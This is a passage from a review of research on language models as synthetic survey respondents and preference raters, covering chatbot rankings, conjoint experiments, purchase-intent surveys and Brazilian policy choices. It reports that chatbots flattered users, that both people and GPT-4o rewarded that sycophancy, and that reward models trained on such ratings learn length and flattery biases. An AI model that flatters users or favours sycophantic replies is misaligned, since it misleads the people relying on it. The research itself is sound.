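The last row shows human self-consistency. Participants rated the chatbots after ranking them, and Kirk and colleagues converted the ratings into a second ranking. Because participants gave both answers in the same session, they may have agreed with themselves more than they would have after a few weeks. The gap between 0.57 and 0.22 is still too large for this alone to explain.

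Some of GPT-4o's success could be due to a general preference for the fine-tuned chatbots, which it shared with people. Kirk and colleagues do not report a shuffled-person test, which the sushi study used to compare simulated rankings with those of randomly chosen people, but the result can be estimated from their worths. If a share p of people prefer one chatbot to another, two unrelated people agree about that pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². The probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree is (2p − 1)², which averages 0.04 over the six pairs. The simulated worths were close to the human ones, so randomly matching simulated and human rankings should also give a tau of about 0.04.

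Popularity alone therefore explains only a small part of the 0.11 and 0.22. The rest may not come from knowledge of the person. In the reading test, GPT-4o could identify poor chatbot answers, which any judge might do without a profile. In the conversation test, participants had different versions of the prompted chatbot, some less popular than others, and GPT-4o talked to the same version as the person. A better control would pair each person's conversations with somebody else's profile. If tau stayed at 0.22, the profile would be adding nothing.

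If human rankings are already available, predicting the average order for everyone has an estimated tau of 0.18, which is also better than the conversation test.

### Length, flattery and position

People and simulated raters shared several biases. Each additional 100 characters a chatbot wrote in a conversation was associated with 15% higher odds that people ranked it first, and the association was similar for GPT-4o. This may be partly because people talk longer to a chatbot they like. But that can't affect the length of the first reply, where an extra 100 characters raised people's odds of choosing it by 57%.

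People and simulated raters also both rewarded sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. The researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, score the conversations for sycophancy from 1 to 10. With length held constant, each extra point raised a chatbot's odds of being ranked first by 18% among people. The paper's regression gives about 32% for simulated raters in the conversation test, a statistically significant difference, although the paper describes the bias as equally strong in both groups. People slightly rewarded chatbots that behaved like a friend, but GPT-4o did not in the conversation test.

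The largest difference involved the order of the chatbots, not what they wrote. Kirk and colleagues randomised that order, so each position should have won about a quarter of the time.

| Position | First place from people | GPT-4o, reading test | GPT-4o, conversation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Second | 23.2% | about 28% | about 24% |
| Third | 24.1% | about 23% | about 23% |
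| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

In the conversation test, a chatbot in first position won six times as often as one in last position, even though the prompt told GPT-4o to ignore the order. The best chatbot had only 1.8 times the worth of the worst. If the researchers had always listed the chatbots in the same order, position would have mattered more than quality.

Randomising the order protects the average ranking because every chatbot gets its share of good positions, but each individual ranking still depends on one random order. A researcher could reduce this error by asking the model to rank the same conversations several times in different orders and averaging the results, which would take a few more calls.

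### Different conversations

GPT-4o also chose a narrower range of topics than the participants did. It tended towards familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work-life balance. Only the participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or British immigration. They also discussed events that happened after GPT-4o was trained, such as the assassination of Charlie Kirk.

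To measure the range, the researchers converted each user's messages into a list of numbers representing their content and computed the distance between every pair of users. They compared the human and simulated distances with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It exceeded 0.90 for every type of session, which means that for some distance, the share of pairs closer than that differed by more than 90 percentage points between people and simulated users. The contrast was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most.

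The simulated users' messages were also less natural than people's (averaging 2.3 on a ten-point scale, compared with 7.3) and more sycophantic (3.4, compared with 1.2, also on a ten-point scale). They often repeated facts from their profiles. The chatbots gave them more opinionated and specific answers than they gave people. When a human user became more flattering, the chatbot tended to flatter more in its next reply, but when a simulated user did, the chatbot tended to flatter less. A developer who used simulated users to check whether flattery escalates during a conversation could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

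Different opening topics don't explain why the conversation test predicted individuals so poorly. When GPT-4o started from the person's own opening message, tau remained at about 0.1 and the top choice was right about 32% of the time.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues present their results as a test of a common, fairly simple method, not of the best possible simulation. A newer model may well have less position bias, but it would still have to infer a person's taste in chatbots from a profile that may contain little information about it.

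### Learning from a person's past choices

A rater's past choices are more direct evidence of their taste than their age or occupation. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of information by having Llama 3.3 70B predict which of two replies a participant preferred in the original PRISM ratings. The model was right 54.4% of the time with no information about the person, 53.9% with demographic details, and 57.8% with selected examples of the person's past choices. With a written profile it had inferred from those choices, it was right 53.8% of the time, no better than with demographics.

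These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only pairs on which several AI judges disagreed. Still, a reward model of the same size, trained on many people's choices and given no information about the individual, reached 63.5%. Data on what people generally like was more useful than a few examples from the person being simulated. This is consistent with the small difference between the personal and pooled chatbots in PRISM-X.

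He and colleagues studied the use of past judgements in more detail in July 2026. They had 32 professional annotators compare pairs of replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, and let them answer "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, who judged 100 pairs each. The researchers drew examples from 40 of each annotator's judgements and had four models predict the other 60. The prompts contained one, two, four or eight examples, with or without the annotator's spoken explanation and a log of their mouse movements and clicks.

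Without examples, the models matched the annotator's answer 45.2% of the time for harmlessness and 49.6% for helpfulness. With examples, the averages over all 64 combinations of model and prompt rose to 48.0% and 51.0%. Explanations helped most, raising the averages to 50.5% and 53.7%. Adding the interface logs to plain judgements made the predictions worse. The most accurate set-up for harmlessness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, reached 58.1% for harmlessness and 55.8% for helpfulness. But He and colleagues picked it from the 64 combinations using the same test answers, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy.

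As a control similar to the shuffled-person test, they scored predictions based on other annotators' examples against the target annotator's answers. Predictions based on the target annotator's own examples were more accurate by 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, so the models learned something about individuals. They say that this advantage is negligible with one example and grows with more. That is true for harmlessness, where it rises from zero to about four points, but for helpfulness it is already four points with one example and barely changes.

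Another simple baseline always predicts the annotator's most frequent answer, regardless of the replies. The next table covers pairs on which at least two of the three annotators agreed.

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer across all annotators | 45.1% | 34.3% |
| The annotator's own most frequent answer | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| Models with the annotator's examples, average | 49.0% | 52.7% |
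| Majority answer of three annotators on that pair | 79.8% | 76.7% |

The models were less accurate on harmlessness than simply guessing the annotator's habitual answer, and more accurate on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant across all test pairs. The majority answer has an unfair advantage because one of its three votes is the annotator's own. Its accuracy still suggests that two colleagues' opinions of a pair are far more informative than examples of the annotator's past work.

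The models' main difficulty was predicting neutral answers. Annotators gave them for 44% of harmlessness comparisons and 31% of helpfulness comparisons. The models gave them at most 4% of the time without examples and 10% to 20% of the time with examples. The prompt design may have contributed. When a model had to predict whether an annotator would have a preference at all, its examples were balanced between neutral and other answers wherever possible, so they contained little information about how often that annotator answered "neutral", which is the information the simple baseline uses.

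The examples that worked best included an explanation, which took an annotator about five minutes on top of the minute for the judgement. Eight explained examples therefore took as long as 45 to 50 plain judgements. Simulating the annotator saves time only if the developer needs many more judgements than that from the same person.

### Training on the errors

How much such errors harm a chatbot depends on whether they favour certain replies. Position bias mostly acts as noise if the developer randomises the order. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, but position alone decides 40% of the simulated choices. A's share then falls to 62%:

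0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.

Under Bradley-Terry, the difference in utility shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. A reward model would still learn that A is better, but it would underestimate by how much and need more data to detect small differences. The damage is worse without randomisation, because if a new chatbot's replies always came first, the reward model would learn to favour whatever distinguishes that chatbot's style.

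Simulated raters that rarely give neutral answers create preferences that people don't have. If most annotators find two replies equally harmless, the reward model should give them similar scores. A simulated rater that nearly always picks one, and does so for a consistent reason such as length, trains the reward model to score replies on that basis.

More data can't remove a bias towards length or flattery, because the bias favours the same kind of answer in every comparison. Human data has this problem too. On average, the two chatbots that Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned on human ratings wrote about 300 characters more per conversation than the other two and scored half a point higher for sycophancy. Simulated raters would reproduce this effect and might strengthen it, because their bias was larger in the conversation test. Closely matching human rankings therefore doesn't guarantee a better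 chatbot, since people may reward flattery in a short test that they would not want over months of use.

Errors about individuals matter most for personalised chatbots. A chatbot trained on simulated choices would learn what GPT-4o associates with a profile, which may differ from what the person likes. The narrow range of topics also means that training would include few contested or very personal conversations, where people's preferences may differ most.

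### Deciding whose answers to collect

A developer can also combine synthetic and human judgements, using people where the model is most likely to be wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, proposed a way to choose those cases in October 2026. A small model first predicts every person's choice between every pair of replies. Three larger models make their own predictions, and the method estimates the small model's error as

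expected squared error = m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p².

Here p is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first reply, and m is the average probability from the larger models. If p is 0.9 and m is 0.5, the expected error is 0.41. If both are 0.9, it is only 0.09, so a human answer would seem less valuable.

The method then weighs each expected improvement by who would benefit. It can favour people whose preferences the current labels represent poorly, or a group the developer considers especially important. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, and gave no extra priority to people whose preferences were predicted poorly, that tenth received more than a third of the labels.

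In the main experiment, the method obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons and kept the small model's predictions for the rest. A chatbot trained on this mixture achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement that came from replacing all the predictions with true labels, compared with 50% to 59% for the best competing method. In absolute terms, the new method led that competitor by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on a measure of prediction quality, which implies that the full improvement from true labels was about one to two points.

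The "true" labels in this experiment came from a language model that judged replies for invented people. The larger models may have been good at locating errors because they resembled the model that produced the labels. With real people, all the models could make the same mistake. If they all gave a reply a 90% chance of being preferred because it was long, but the real chance was 50%, the method would estimate an error of 0.09 when the true figure was 0.41, and it would use its human labels on other comparisons. A developer could reduce this risk by reserving some human labels for randomly chosen comparisons. The developer could also use these randomly sampled votes to correct synthetic averages statistically, as in the Brazilian policy survey discussed later.

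## Product choices and purchase surveys

A firm that designs products wants to know which features to change, and a ranking of finished products doesn't show that. In conjoint analysis, people choose between products that differ in several features, and the researcher estimates how much each feature affected their choices.

### From choices to feature weights

The usual model assumes that a product's utility is the sum of the weights of its features, also called part-worths. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the difference between two utilities into the chance that one product beats the other. Take laptops with a long or short battery life, a large or small screen, and a price of €600 or €900. Eight laptops are possible, and a survey shows four of them:

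| Laptop | Battery | Screen | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Long | Small | €900 |
| Q | Short | Large | €900 |
| R | Short | Small | €600 |
| S | Long | Large | €600 |

Suppose 65% of respondents prefer P to Q, 57% prefer P to R, and 75% prefer S to P. These shares correspond to utility differences of about 0.6, 0.3 and 1.1. P and Q have the same price, so long battery life is worth 0.6 more than a large screen. P and R have the same screen, so long battery life is worth 0.3 more than the lower price. S and P have the same battery, so the large screen and the lower price are together worth 1.1. The only weights that fit are 1.0 for the battery, 0.4 for the screen and 0.7 for the price.

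Adding up the weights also ranks the four laptops that nobody saw. A laptop with a long battery life, small screen and low price scores 1.7. One with a long battery life, large screen and high price scores 1.4, one with a short battery life, large screen and low price scores 1.1, and one with none of these advantages scores 0. The weights also give people's willingness to pay for a feature, which is the feature's weight divided by the weight of price, times the price difference. If saving €300 has a weight of 0.7, a large screen with a weight of 0.4 is worth about €171.

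Errors in the weights can change this ranking even if every weight has the right sign. If synthetic respondents gave price a weight of 1.4 instead of 0.7, the cheap laptop with the short battery life would score 1.8 and overtake the expensive one, which scores 1.4. Doubling all the weights would leave the ranking and the willingness to pay unchanged but would raise the predicted share for the best unseen laptop against the second best from 57% to 65%.

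### Synthetic participants in published experiments

Political scientists use conjoint experiments to study preferences for candidates and policies. They usually report the average marginal component effect, which is how much changing one feature of a profile affects the chance that people choose it, averaged over the other features. If people choose 55% of the experienced candidates they see and 45% of the inexperienced ones, the effect of experience is 10 percentage points.

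*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, September 2026) repeated six published studies with synthetic participants. The studies used 13 experimental set-ups and covered climate agreements, climate migration, immigration, housing, and attitudes to women in politics. Each synthetic participant had the demographic traits of a real one and saw the same pairs of profiles. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama models. The researchers chose not to use expensive reasoning models, so the results show how affordable models perform, not the best that current models can do.

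| What they compared | Standard for a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often each feature appears in chosen profiles | Distance below 0.3 | Met by every model in every set-up |
| Direction of the effects | Same sign for over 70% | Usually met, or close |
| Size of the effects | Typical error below 5 points | Often missed |
| Synthetic effects inside the human 95% confidence interval | Over 70% | Rarely met |
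| Complete combinations of features chosen | No significant difference | Missed in 73% of 165 tests |
| Choices of individual participants | Accuracy score above 0.7 | Never met |

The uniform success in the first row means little, because random choices would probably have passed too. If 80% of the profiles that people chose had one version of a two-version feature, about 50% of randomly chosen profiles would have it, and the distance between those two distributions is only 0.23. The sign test is more informative, although guessing would get half of the signs right.

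The errors in size are large relative to the effects. According to Hung and colleagues, the median effect in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments is five points, so a typical error above five points is at least as large as a typical effect. For climate agreements, the models got the directions of the effects right but their sizes badly wrong. They came closest on immigration but still missed the five-point standard. These measures don't show whether the models generally overestimated or underestimated the effects.

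Hung and colleagues suspect that the models replace people's differing views with the most common one, which would explain why they reproduced the popularity of single features but not the combinations. Results were weaker for subgroups than overall, and for some subgroups in the housing study the median correlation with the human effects was negative. Switching models often changed an effect by more than its sampling error, while changing the temperature mattered much less. The original studies may also have been in the models' training data, so the models could do worse on a new experiment.

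Product studies show similarly mixed results. Tigre and Souto cite a laptop study by Brand and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's estimates of willingness to pay for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of people's. Its estimate for a built-in projector was about three times people's, perhaps because so few laptops have one. GPT-4o's estimates for the projector were close to people's.

### Replicas of individual customers

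In *Your Reviews Replicate You* (April 2026), Xuan, Hwang and Lee gave the model much more information about each person. They collected up to 1,000 posts and comments from each of 200 active users of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. For every question, a search program retrieved the user's most relevant posts and added them to the prompt.

To test the replicas, the researchers found 163 posts in which a user compared two versions of a feature and stated a preference. One user, for example, considered 4K resolution overrated and preferred 1440p. The replica had to predict the preference from earlier posts alone. The paper reports an accuracy of 87.73% but also states that 149 of the 163 answers were correct, which would be 91.4%. (An accuracy of 87.73% corresponds to 143 correct answers.)

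Both figures are far above the 50% expected from guessing. A harder baseline to beat would be always picking the version that most forum users prefer. Xuan and colleagues give examples of replicas that correctly went against the usual preference, but they don't report how much the retrieved posts improved accuracy.

Each replica, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then chose one monitor from each of 16 pairs. The two monitors in a pair differed in all five features.

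| Preferred version | Weight |
|---|---|
| OLED panel instead of IPS | 0.774 |
| 4K resolution instead of 8K | 0.688 |
| 34-inch screen instead of 27-inch | 0.484 |
| 240 Hz refresh rate instead of 120 Hz | 0.376 |
| Ultrawide shape instead of standard | 0.033 |

Every feature except shape had a statistically significant effect. The weights look plausible, but the real users never made these choices. The researchers call this the study's most fundamental limitation. Price was not one of the features, so the weights can't be converted into willingness to pay.

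The regression also contains a constant of 0.795, larger than the weight of any feature. In paired choices, a constant normally measures a preference for one position. If it does here, a replica choosing between two equally good monitors would pick the one in the favoured position 69% of the time. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the first option 63% of the time. The survey design balanced the features across positions, so such a bias should not have changed the weights much. Xuan and colleagues also tried asking for full rankings, but the replicas followed the instructions less reliably and answered less consistently than with pairs.

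Kinzinger and Hartmann's own experiment, from June 2026, used survey records instead of posts. They built digital twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. With no information about the person, Alibaba's Qwen 3 was 65% to 66% accurate. Adding demographic facts raised accuracy to 71%, and adding 728 further answers raised it to 76%. The correlation across people rose from 0.27 to 0.50. The study's best results were an accuracy of 78.8% and, with a different model, a correlation of 0.59.

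These results for individuals are much better than those most persona studies report, and they came from the quantity of information used. Adding questions at random helped as much as starting with those on which people differ most. But only about seven of the 183 test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others concerned work, income, housing and migration, where one fact about a person often implies another. Someone's rent and occupation help predict their income but may be of little use in predicting which toothpaste they would buy.

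### Turning written answers into ratings

Firms also test products by describing a single idea and asking people how likely they would be to buy it, from 1 to 5. Firms then rank the ideas by average rating. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (October 2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues simulated 57 such surveys, in which 9,300 Americans had rated personal care products. All the researchers worked for the consultancy PyMC Labs or for Colgate-Palmolive, and both companies stand to gain if the method works.

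Their method, semantic similarity rating, lets the model answer in words:

1. The prompt describes a person (age, sex, income and so on, where known) and shows the product idea, usually as a picture with text.
2. The model writes a short reply to the question of how likely it is to buy the product.
3. An embedding model converts the reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference sentences, one for each rating.
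4. A program computes how similar the reply is to each reference sentence, subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose the similarities to the sentences for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.46. Subtracting 0.30 from each leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.16. Dividing these by their sum gives 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%, for an average rating of 3.96. Without the subtraction, the percentages would be nearly equal, at 15%, 17%, 20%, 25% and 23%. Maier and colleagues repeated the calculation with six sets of reference sentences and averaged the results.

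A single reply therefore produces a spread over four ratings, so the panel would appear to contain different opinions even if every synthetic customer wrote the same sentence. Much of the variety comes from the formula, as it does with rankings drawn from verbalised scores, so a realistic spread doesn't show that the synthetic customers disagree as people do.

### Order and spread of the purchase ratings

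To measure how well the synthetic ratings reproduced the human ranking of the 57 products, the researchers correlated the two sets of average ratings. They then divided the result by the correlation between two random halves of the human respondents. They call this second correlation test-retest reliability, although no respondent answered twice. The table gives the corrected correlation as a percentage, followed by a figure for how closely the spread of synthetic ratings matched the human spread, where 1 is a perfect match.

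| Model and product description | Model gives a number | Model writes a reply, then rates it | Model writes a reply, program compares it with reference sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, picture | 82%, 0.26 | 85%, 0.72 | 90%, 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 90%, 0.36 | 69%, 0.64 | 83%, 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, picture | 80%, 0.39 | 92%, 0.59 | 91%, 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text only | 68%, 0.45 | 74%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.80 |
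| Gemini 2.0 Flash, picture, no personal details | – | 64%, 0.67 | 16%, 0.91 |

Reference sentences gave the most realistic spread of ratings in every comparison. When the models gave a number directly, they nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The models' occasional 2s and 4s were still enough to rank the products fairly well. Reference sentences had no reliable advantage for ranking. With text descriptions, GPT-4o ranked products better when it gave a number directly than with reference sentences, and Gemini did about as well when it rated its own replies.

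When Gemini was given no personal details (last row), its ratings matched the human spread best but carried almost no information about which products people preferred. This is possible because people's average ratings were close to 4 for nearly every product, so using one typical distribution for all 57 products would also score well on spread.

The headline figure of 90% compares the method with repeating the survey on another group half the original size. The paper treats this as the maximum possible, but a perfect forecast could score higher because it would have no sampling noise of its own. The published figures imply that the two halves of the human sample correlated at about 0.75. A synthetic panel that predicted the true averages exactly would then correlate with either half at about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75) and score 115%. The method's 90% is about 78% of that maximum. The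 uncorrected correlation was 0.72, which corresponds to putting roughly three quarters of product pairs in the right order if the averages are normally distributed.

The result is still useful. A conventional program trained on half of the surveys, using the respondents' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source, scored only 65% on the other half, compared with 88% for the reference sentences. The surveys were also the company's own, so their results are less likely to be in the models' training data than those of published experiments.

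The main doubt is whether the method would do as well on new surveys, because Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference sentences by hand on the same 57 surveys they used to test it. When they wrote new sentences for a different question, about how relevant each product was, the method scored 82% for order, compared with 91% when the model rated its own replies.

### Tests by other researchers

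*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tested only the step from text to rating. Using reference sentences gave exactly the right rating for 65% to 77% of the 69 test answers, compared with 87% when Claude rated the text and 83% when GPT-4o did. The wording of the reference sentences mattered most. Everyday language raised accuracy by 29 percentage points over formal language.

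The paper nevertheless favours reference sentences, because ratings by a language model had only about a quarter as much variance. But higher variance is an advantage only if it reflects real differences between answers, and mistakes also add variance. Human ratings of the same texts are needed to settle which method's variance is right.

*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) examines the explanations that come with the ratings. Maier and colleagues present these explanations as an extra benefit, since synthetic customers give more detailed reasons than people do. In Pandey and Jajoo's study, 94 Indian women rated three sunscreens, priced from 499 to 1,299 rupees, and explained their ratings. The researchers coded whether each reason, such as price or trust in the claims, counted for or against buying.

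The women's reasons substantially improved predictions of their ratings. The simulated reasons often sounded plausible but repeated the product description instead of capturing why a particular woman accepted or rejected the sunscreen. A firm could therefore conclude from a synthetic panel that customers like the dermatologist's endorsement when the panel was only repeating the description. Pandey and Jajoo also work for a company, Kairosity, and their sample is small. Neither study tests whether the method can rank a large set of new products.

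### Why the results conflict

Maier and colleagues' results look much better than those of Hung and colleagues, yet both studies used GPT-4o with short demographic profiles. Recall of published results should have favoured Hung and colleagues' conjoint experiments instead. Part of the conflict comes from the studies' different measures. Correlation is unaffected by errors that shift or stretch all the ratings, so a panel that mostly answered 3 could score 80%. Hung and colleagues also required the effect sizes to be right. On correlation alone, the models did very well in two of Hung and colleagues' six studies, those on immigration and climate agreements.

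The tasks also differ. A purchase survey measures one overall judgement of each product, while a conjoint experiment estimates the separate weight of every feature. Errors in those weights can cancel out when they are added up for a whole product, so a model may rank finished products well and still be wrong about which feature to improve.

Another reason is that a product's average rating depends mostly on typical answers. In the European data from *Answering the persona, not the person*, the two models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for a person's profile, about twice as strongly as with the person's own answer. The typical answer is enough to produce a decent ranking of products, but not to predict which customer will buy.

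More information does help models predict individuals' answers, as the German twins show and the Reddit replicas may also show. But both studies tested questions that the person's own records probably held strong clues to. Neither compared simulated choices between complete products with the choices of the same real people.

### Checking a panel before using it

Tigre and Souto (2026) propose three checks for deciding whether to trust a synthetic consumer panel, correct it or abandon it.

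The cheapest check compares the synthetic profiles with the firm's customers. If the two groups differ, the firm can give more weight to synthetic customers who resemble real ones, but this leaves less usable information. The effective sample size measures how much:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights.

Four synthetic customers with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 9 have an effective size of 144/84, or about 1.7. Tigre and Souto consider a panel adequate if its effective size is more than 10% of its actual size, and recommend abandoning it if that share is below 1%.

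For the next check, the firm runs the same survey on at least two language models and compares how they rank the customer segments. A rank correlation above 0.8 is good, and one below 0.5 is a reason to stop. Given how much the conjoint results varied between models, many panels might fail this check. Passing it proves little, because models can share an error. In one example, three models ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans in the same order by how warmly they feel about the Democratic Party, but the models' average scores for Democrats were 90, 84 and 55, while the real average was 73.

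The last check requires human answers. Within each segment, the firm fits a line that predicts people's answers from the synthetic ones. A slope of 1 means that a one-point difference between synthetic answers corresponds to a one-point difference between people's answers. Tigre and Souto accept slopes between 0.5 and 1.5, provided that no segment's slope has the opposite sign. A firm can't justify trusting a panel without this check, and passing it justifies trust only for one kind of question and one version of the model. Their correction method needs even more data, including a list of everyone the firm invited to the human survey, whether or not they replied.

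The checks were applied to digital twins of 2,058 Americans who had said whether they would buy 40 grocery products at given prices. The share of "would buy" answers was 43.1% for the twins and 44.1% for the people, and the slopes were between 0.80 and 0.93, so the panel passed. When the target was only people with high incomes, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28. The drop probably came from using the whole panel to represent one segment. The twins of high-income people seem to have tracked them well, since the slopes for every income group in the full sample were at least 0.87.

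The verdicts are also less clear-cut than the thresholds suggest. In a worked example, the verdict is to abandon the panel for a segment of older rural women, where the slope is 0.48, but only to "correct" it for high incomes, where the slopes are 0.21 to 0.28. The proposed correction applies to a single average, such as the share who would buy, and Tigre and Souto leave product rankings to future work. A firm that wants a ranking would need to hold back some products with known human ratings and check whether the synthetic panel puts them in the right order.

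## Policy proposals in Brazil and the use of small human samples

Researchers need some human answers to check a synthetic panel, and they can also use those answers to train the language model or correct its results. A study of policy preferences in Brazil used them for training. During the 2022 presidential election, visitors to the website Brazucracia chose between pairs of policy proposals, such as investing in clean energy or strengthening a programme of subsidised pharmacies. Most of the 67 proposals came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and seven came from a third candidate, Ciro Gomes.

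Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, analysed 8,719 choices by 267 participants, or about 33 per person but only about four for each of the 2,211 possible pairs. The participants were volunteers and don't represent Brazil, so the researchers treated the 267 as the whole population and asked how well a small sample of them could represent the rest. Gudiño-Rosero gave a fuller account in a doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (October 2026).

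### Training on participants' choices

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. Here each example described a participant (age, sex, education, political ideology, city and state, urban or rural area), listed two proposals as A and B, and ended with the participant's choice. Every choice appeared twice, with the proposals in opposite orders, so A was correct exactly half the time. This mattered because the models always picked the first option before fine-tuning. To save computation, the researchers adjusted only about 12% of each model's parameters. They trained six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all of them small or old by current standards.

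Fine-tuning reduced the preference for the first option but did not remove it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon 7B gave the same answer in both orders for more than 70% of pairs, and the other models did so less often.

### Individual choices and the programme rule

In the main test, the models learned from half of the participants and predicted the choices of the other half. Llama 2 was right 76.7% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon were right 69% to 70% of the time. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, reached 50.8%, no better than guessing. The published margins of error, about 0.15 percentage points, are too small, because chance alone gives a margin of about 1.3 points with some 4,360 test choices. Llama 2's lead is therefore real, but the order of the next three models is uncertain.

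Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing participants always choose the proposal from Lula's programme and conservatives the one from Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose between a proposal from Lula's programme and one from outside it, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. Across six models and four combinations of voter and programme, the models beat the rule in 21 of 24 cases. The three exceptions all involved left-wing participants who chose a proposal from Bolsonaro's programme.

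The comparison is hard to interpret because the paper defines these cases by what the participant chose. If a case contains only left-wing participants who picked Lula's proposal, the rule must be right 100% of the time, not 71%. The 71% is presumably the share of left-wing participants who picked Lula's proposal when they could. If the models' scores cover only those who picked it, a model could score 100% by always predicting Lula's proposal.

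The rule is also a weak baseline because it often makes no prediction. Fifteen proposals appeared in both main programmes, and many pairs come from the same programme. Judging by the published list, the rule distinguishes between the two proposals in only about half of all pairs. If a coin toss decided the rest, the rule would be right about 60% of the time for left-wing participants. On pairs from a single programme, where the rule makes no prediction, the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time.

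That accuracy shows the models learned more than party loyalty, but they may only have learned which proposals are popular. A better baseline would use the training half to measure popularity, then predict the more popular proposal for everyone. Leaving out traits such as education or location made little difference to how well the models reproduced the overall ranking, which is some indirect evidence that popularity explains much of the accuracy.

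All six models predicted left-wing participants more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and graduates more accurately than people without a degree, even after the researchers balanced the training samples.

### Adding predicted choices to a small sample

To rank the proposals, the researchers computed each one's win rate:

win rate = times chosen / times shown.

In the hypothetical town, the library won 150 of its 200 comparisons, so its win rate is 0.75. The researchers then used R², the squared correlation, to measure how closely the win rates from a sample matched those from all 267 participants.

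The researchers drew a random sample, fine-tuned a model on its choices, and had the model use demographic details to predict the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants. They added these predictions to the sample's real choices and recalculated the win rates. With a 5% sample, which gave about 13 real people and 51 simulated ones, R² rose from about 0.30 to about 0.75. With a 25% sample, or 67 people, R² rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Gudiño-Rosero reports that the method helps only when the sample contains less than about 30% of the participants.

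The starting R² of 0.30 looks low. In a separate check, win rates from two non-overlapping samples of 53 people agreed with an R² of 0.72. If random error shrinks with sample size in the usual way, 13 people should match the full group with an R² of about 0.6, and 53 people with about 0.88. By that calculation, 13 people plus the model match the full group about as well as 25 people would alone. This is still a useful saving, but a much smaller one than the rise from 0.30 suggests. Very uneven numbers of choices per person, or an unlucky draw, might explain the low starting figure.

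Predicting more choices for people already in the sample worked even better, probably because the model could then learn from some of each person's own choices. Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo a summary of the participant's favoured programme worked less well than fine-tuning, especially for larger samples. Combining the six models by majority vote worked no better than using them individually.

### Why pooling can bias a ranking

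The Brazilian method pools real and predicted choices as if both came from people. Suppose 48 of 100 people choose clean energy over pharmacies, and a model predicts that 620 of 1,000 others would do the same. The pooled share is (48 + 620)/1,100, or 60.7%, with an apparent margin of error of about three points. The pooled data show a clear majority for clean energy even though the people surveyed were almost evenly split. More synthetic answers would only bring the result closer to 62% and shrink the margin further.

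Errors of this kind distort a ranking when they favour one type of proposal. A model that overstates people's concern for the climate, as both models in the European attitude study did, would probably rank every environmental proposal too high, and generating more synthetic data would not correct this.

Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, used a conjoint survey about COVID-19 vaccines to demonstrate the problem. As they added more model answers to 50 real ones, the error in the estimated feature weights did not shrink, and for most models it grew. Adding real answers instead brought the error towards zero.

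Pooling can still help a very small sample, as in Brazil, because it reduces random error, though it adds bias. When opinion on a pair of proposals is evenly split, the share preferring one of them, estimated from 17 people, has a typical random error of about 12 percentage points. A model that is off by 12 points on that pair is about as accurate as those 17 people, however many answers it produces. Relying on the model may be worthwhile with 13 people, but it would make the estimate worse with several hundred.

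### Correcting the average error

A researcher can remove the bias by also asking the model to predict the answers of the people who took part. In the example, suppose it predicts that 60 of the 100 respondents will choose clean energy, but only 48 do. The model has overestimated support by 12 percentage points, so the researcher subtracts 12 points from the 62% average for the other 1,000 people, which gives 50%.

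The result differs slightly from the respondents' 48% because the model predicted clean energy a little more often for the 1,000 others than for the 100 respondents. This suggests that the sample had slightly too few supporters of clean energy. The correction keeps the differences the model predicted between people and removes its overall bias.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. A later version multiplies every prediction by a weight, λ:

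estimate = λ × average prediction for the others + average of (human answer − λ × prediction) among respondents.

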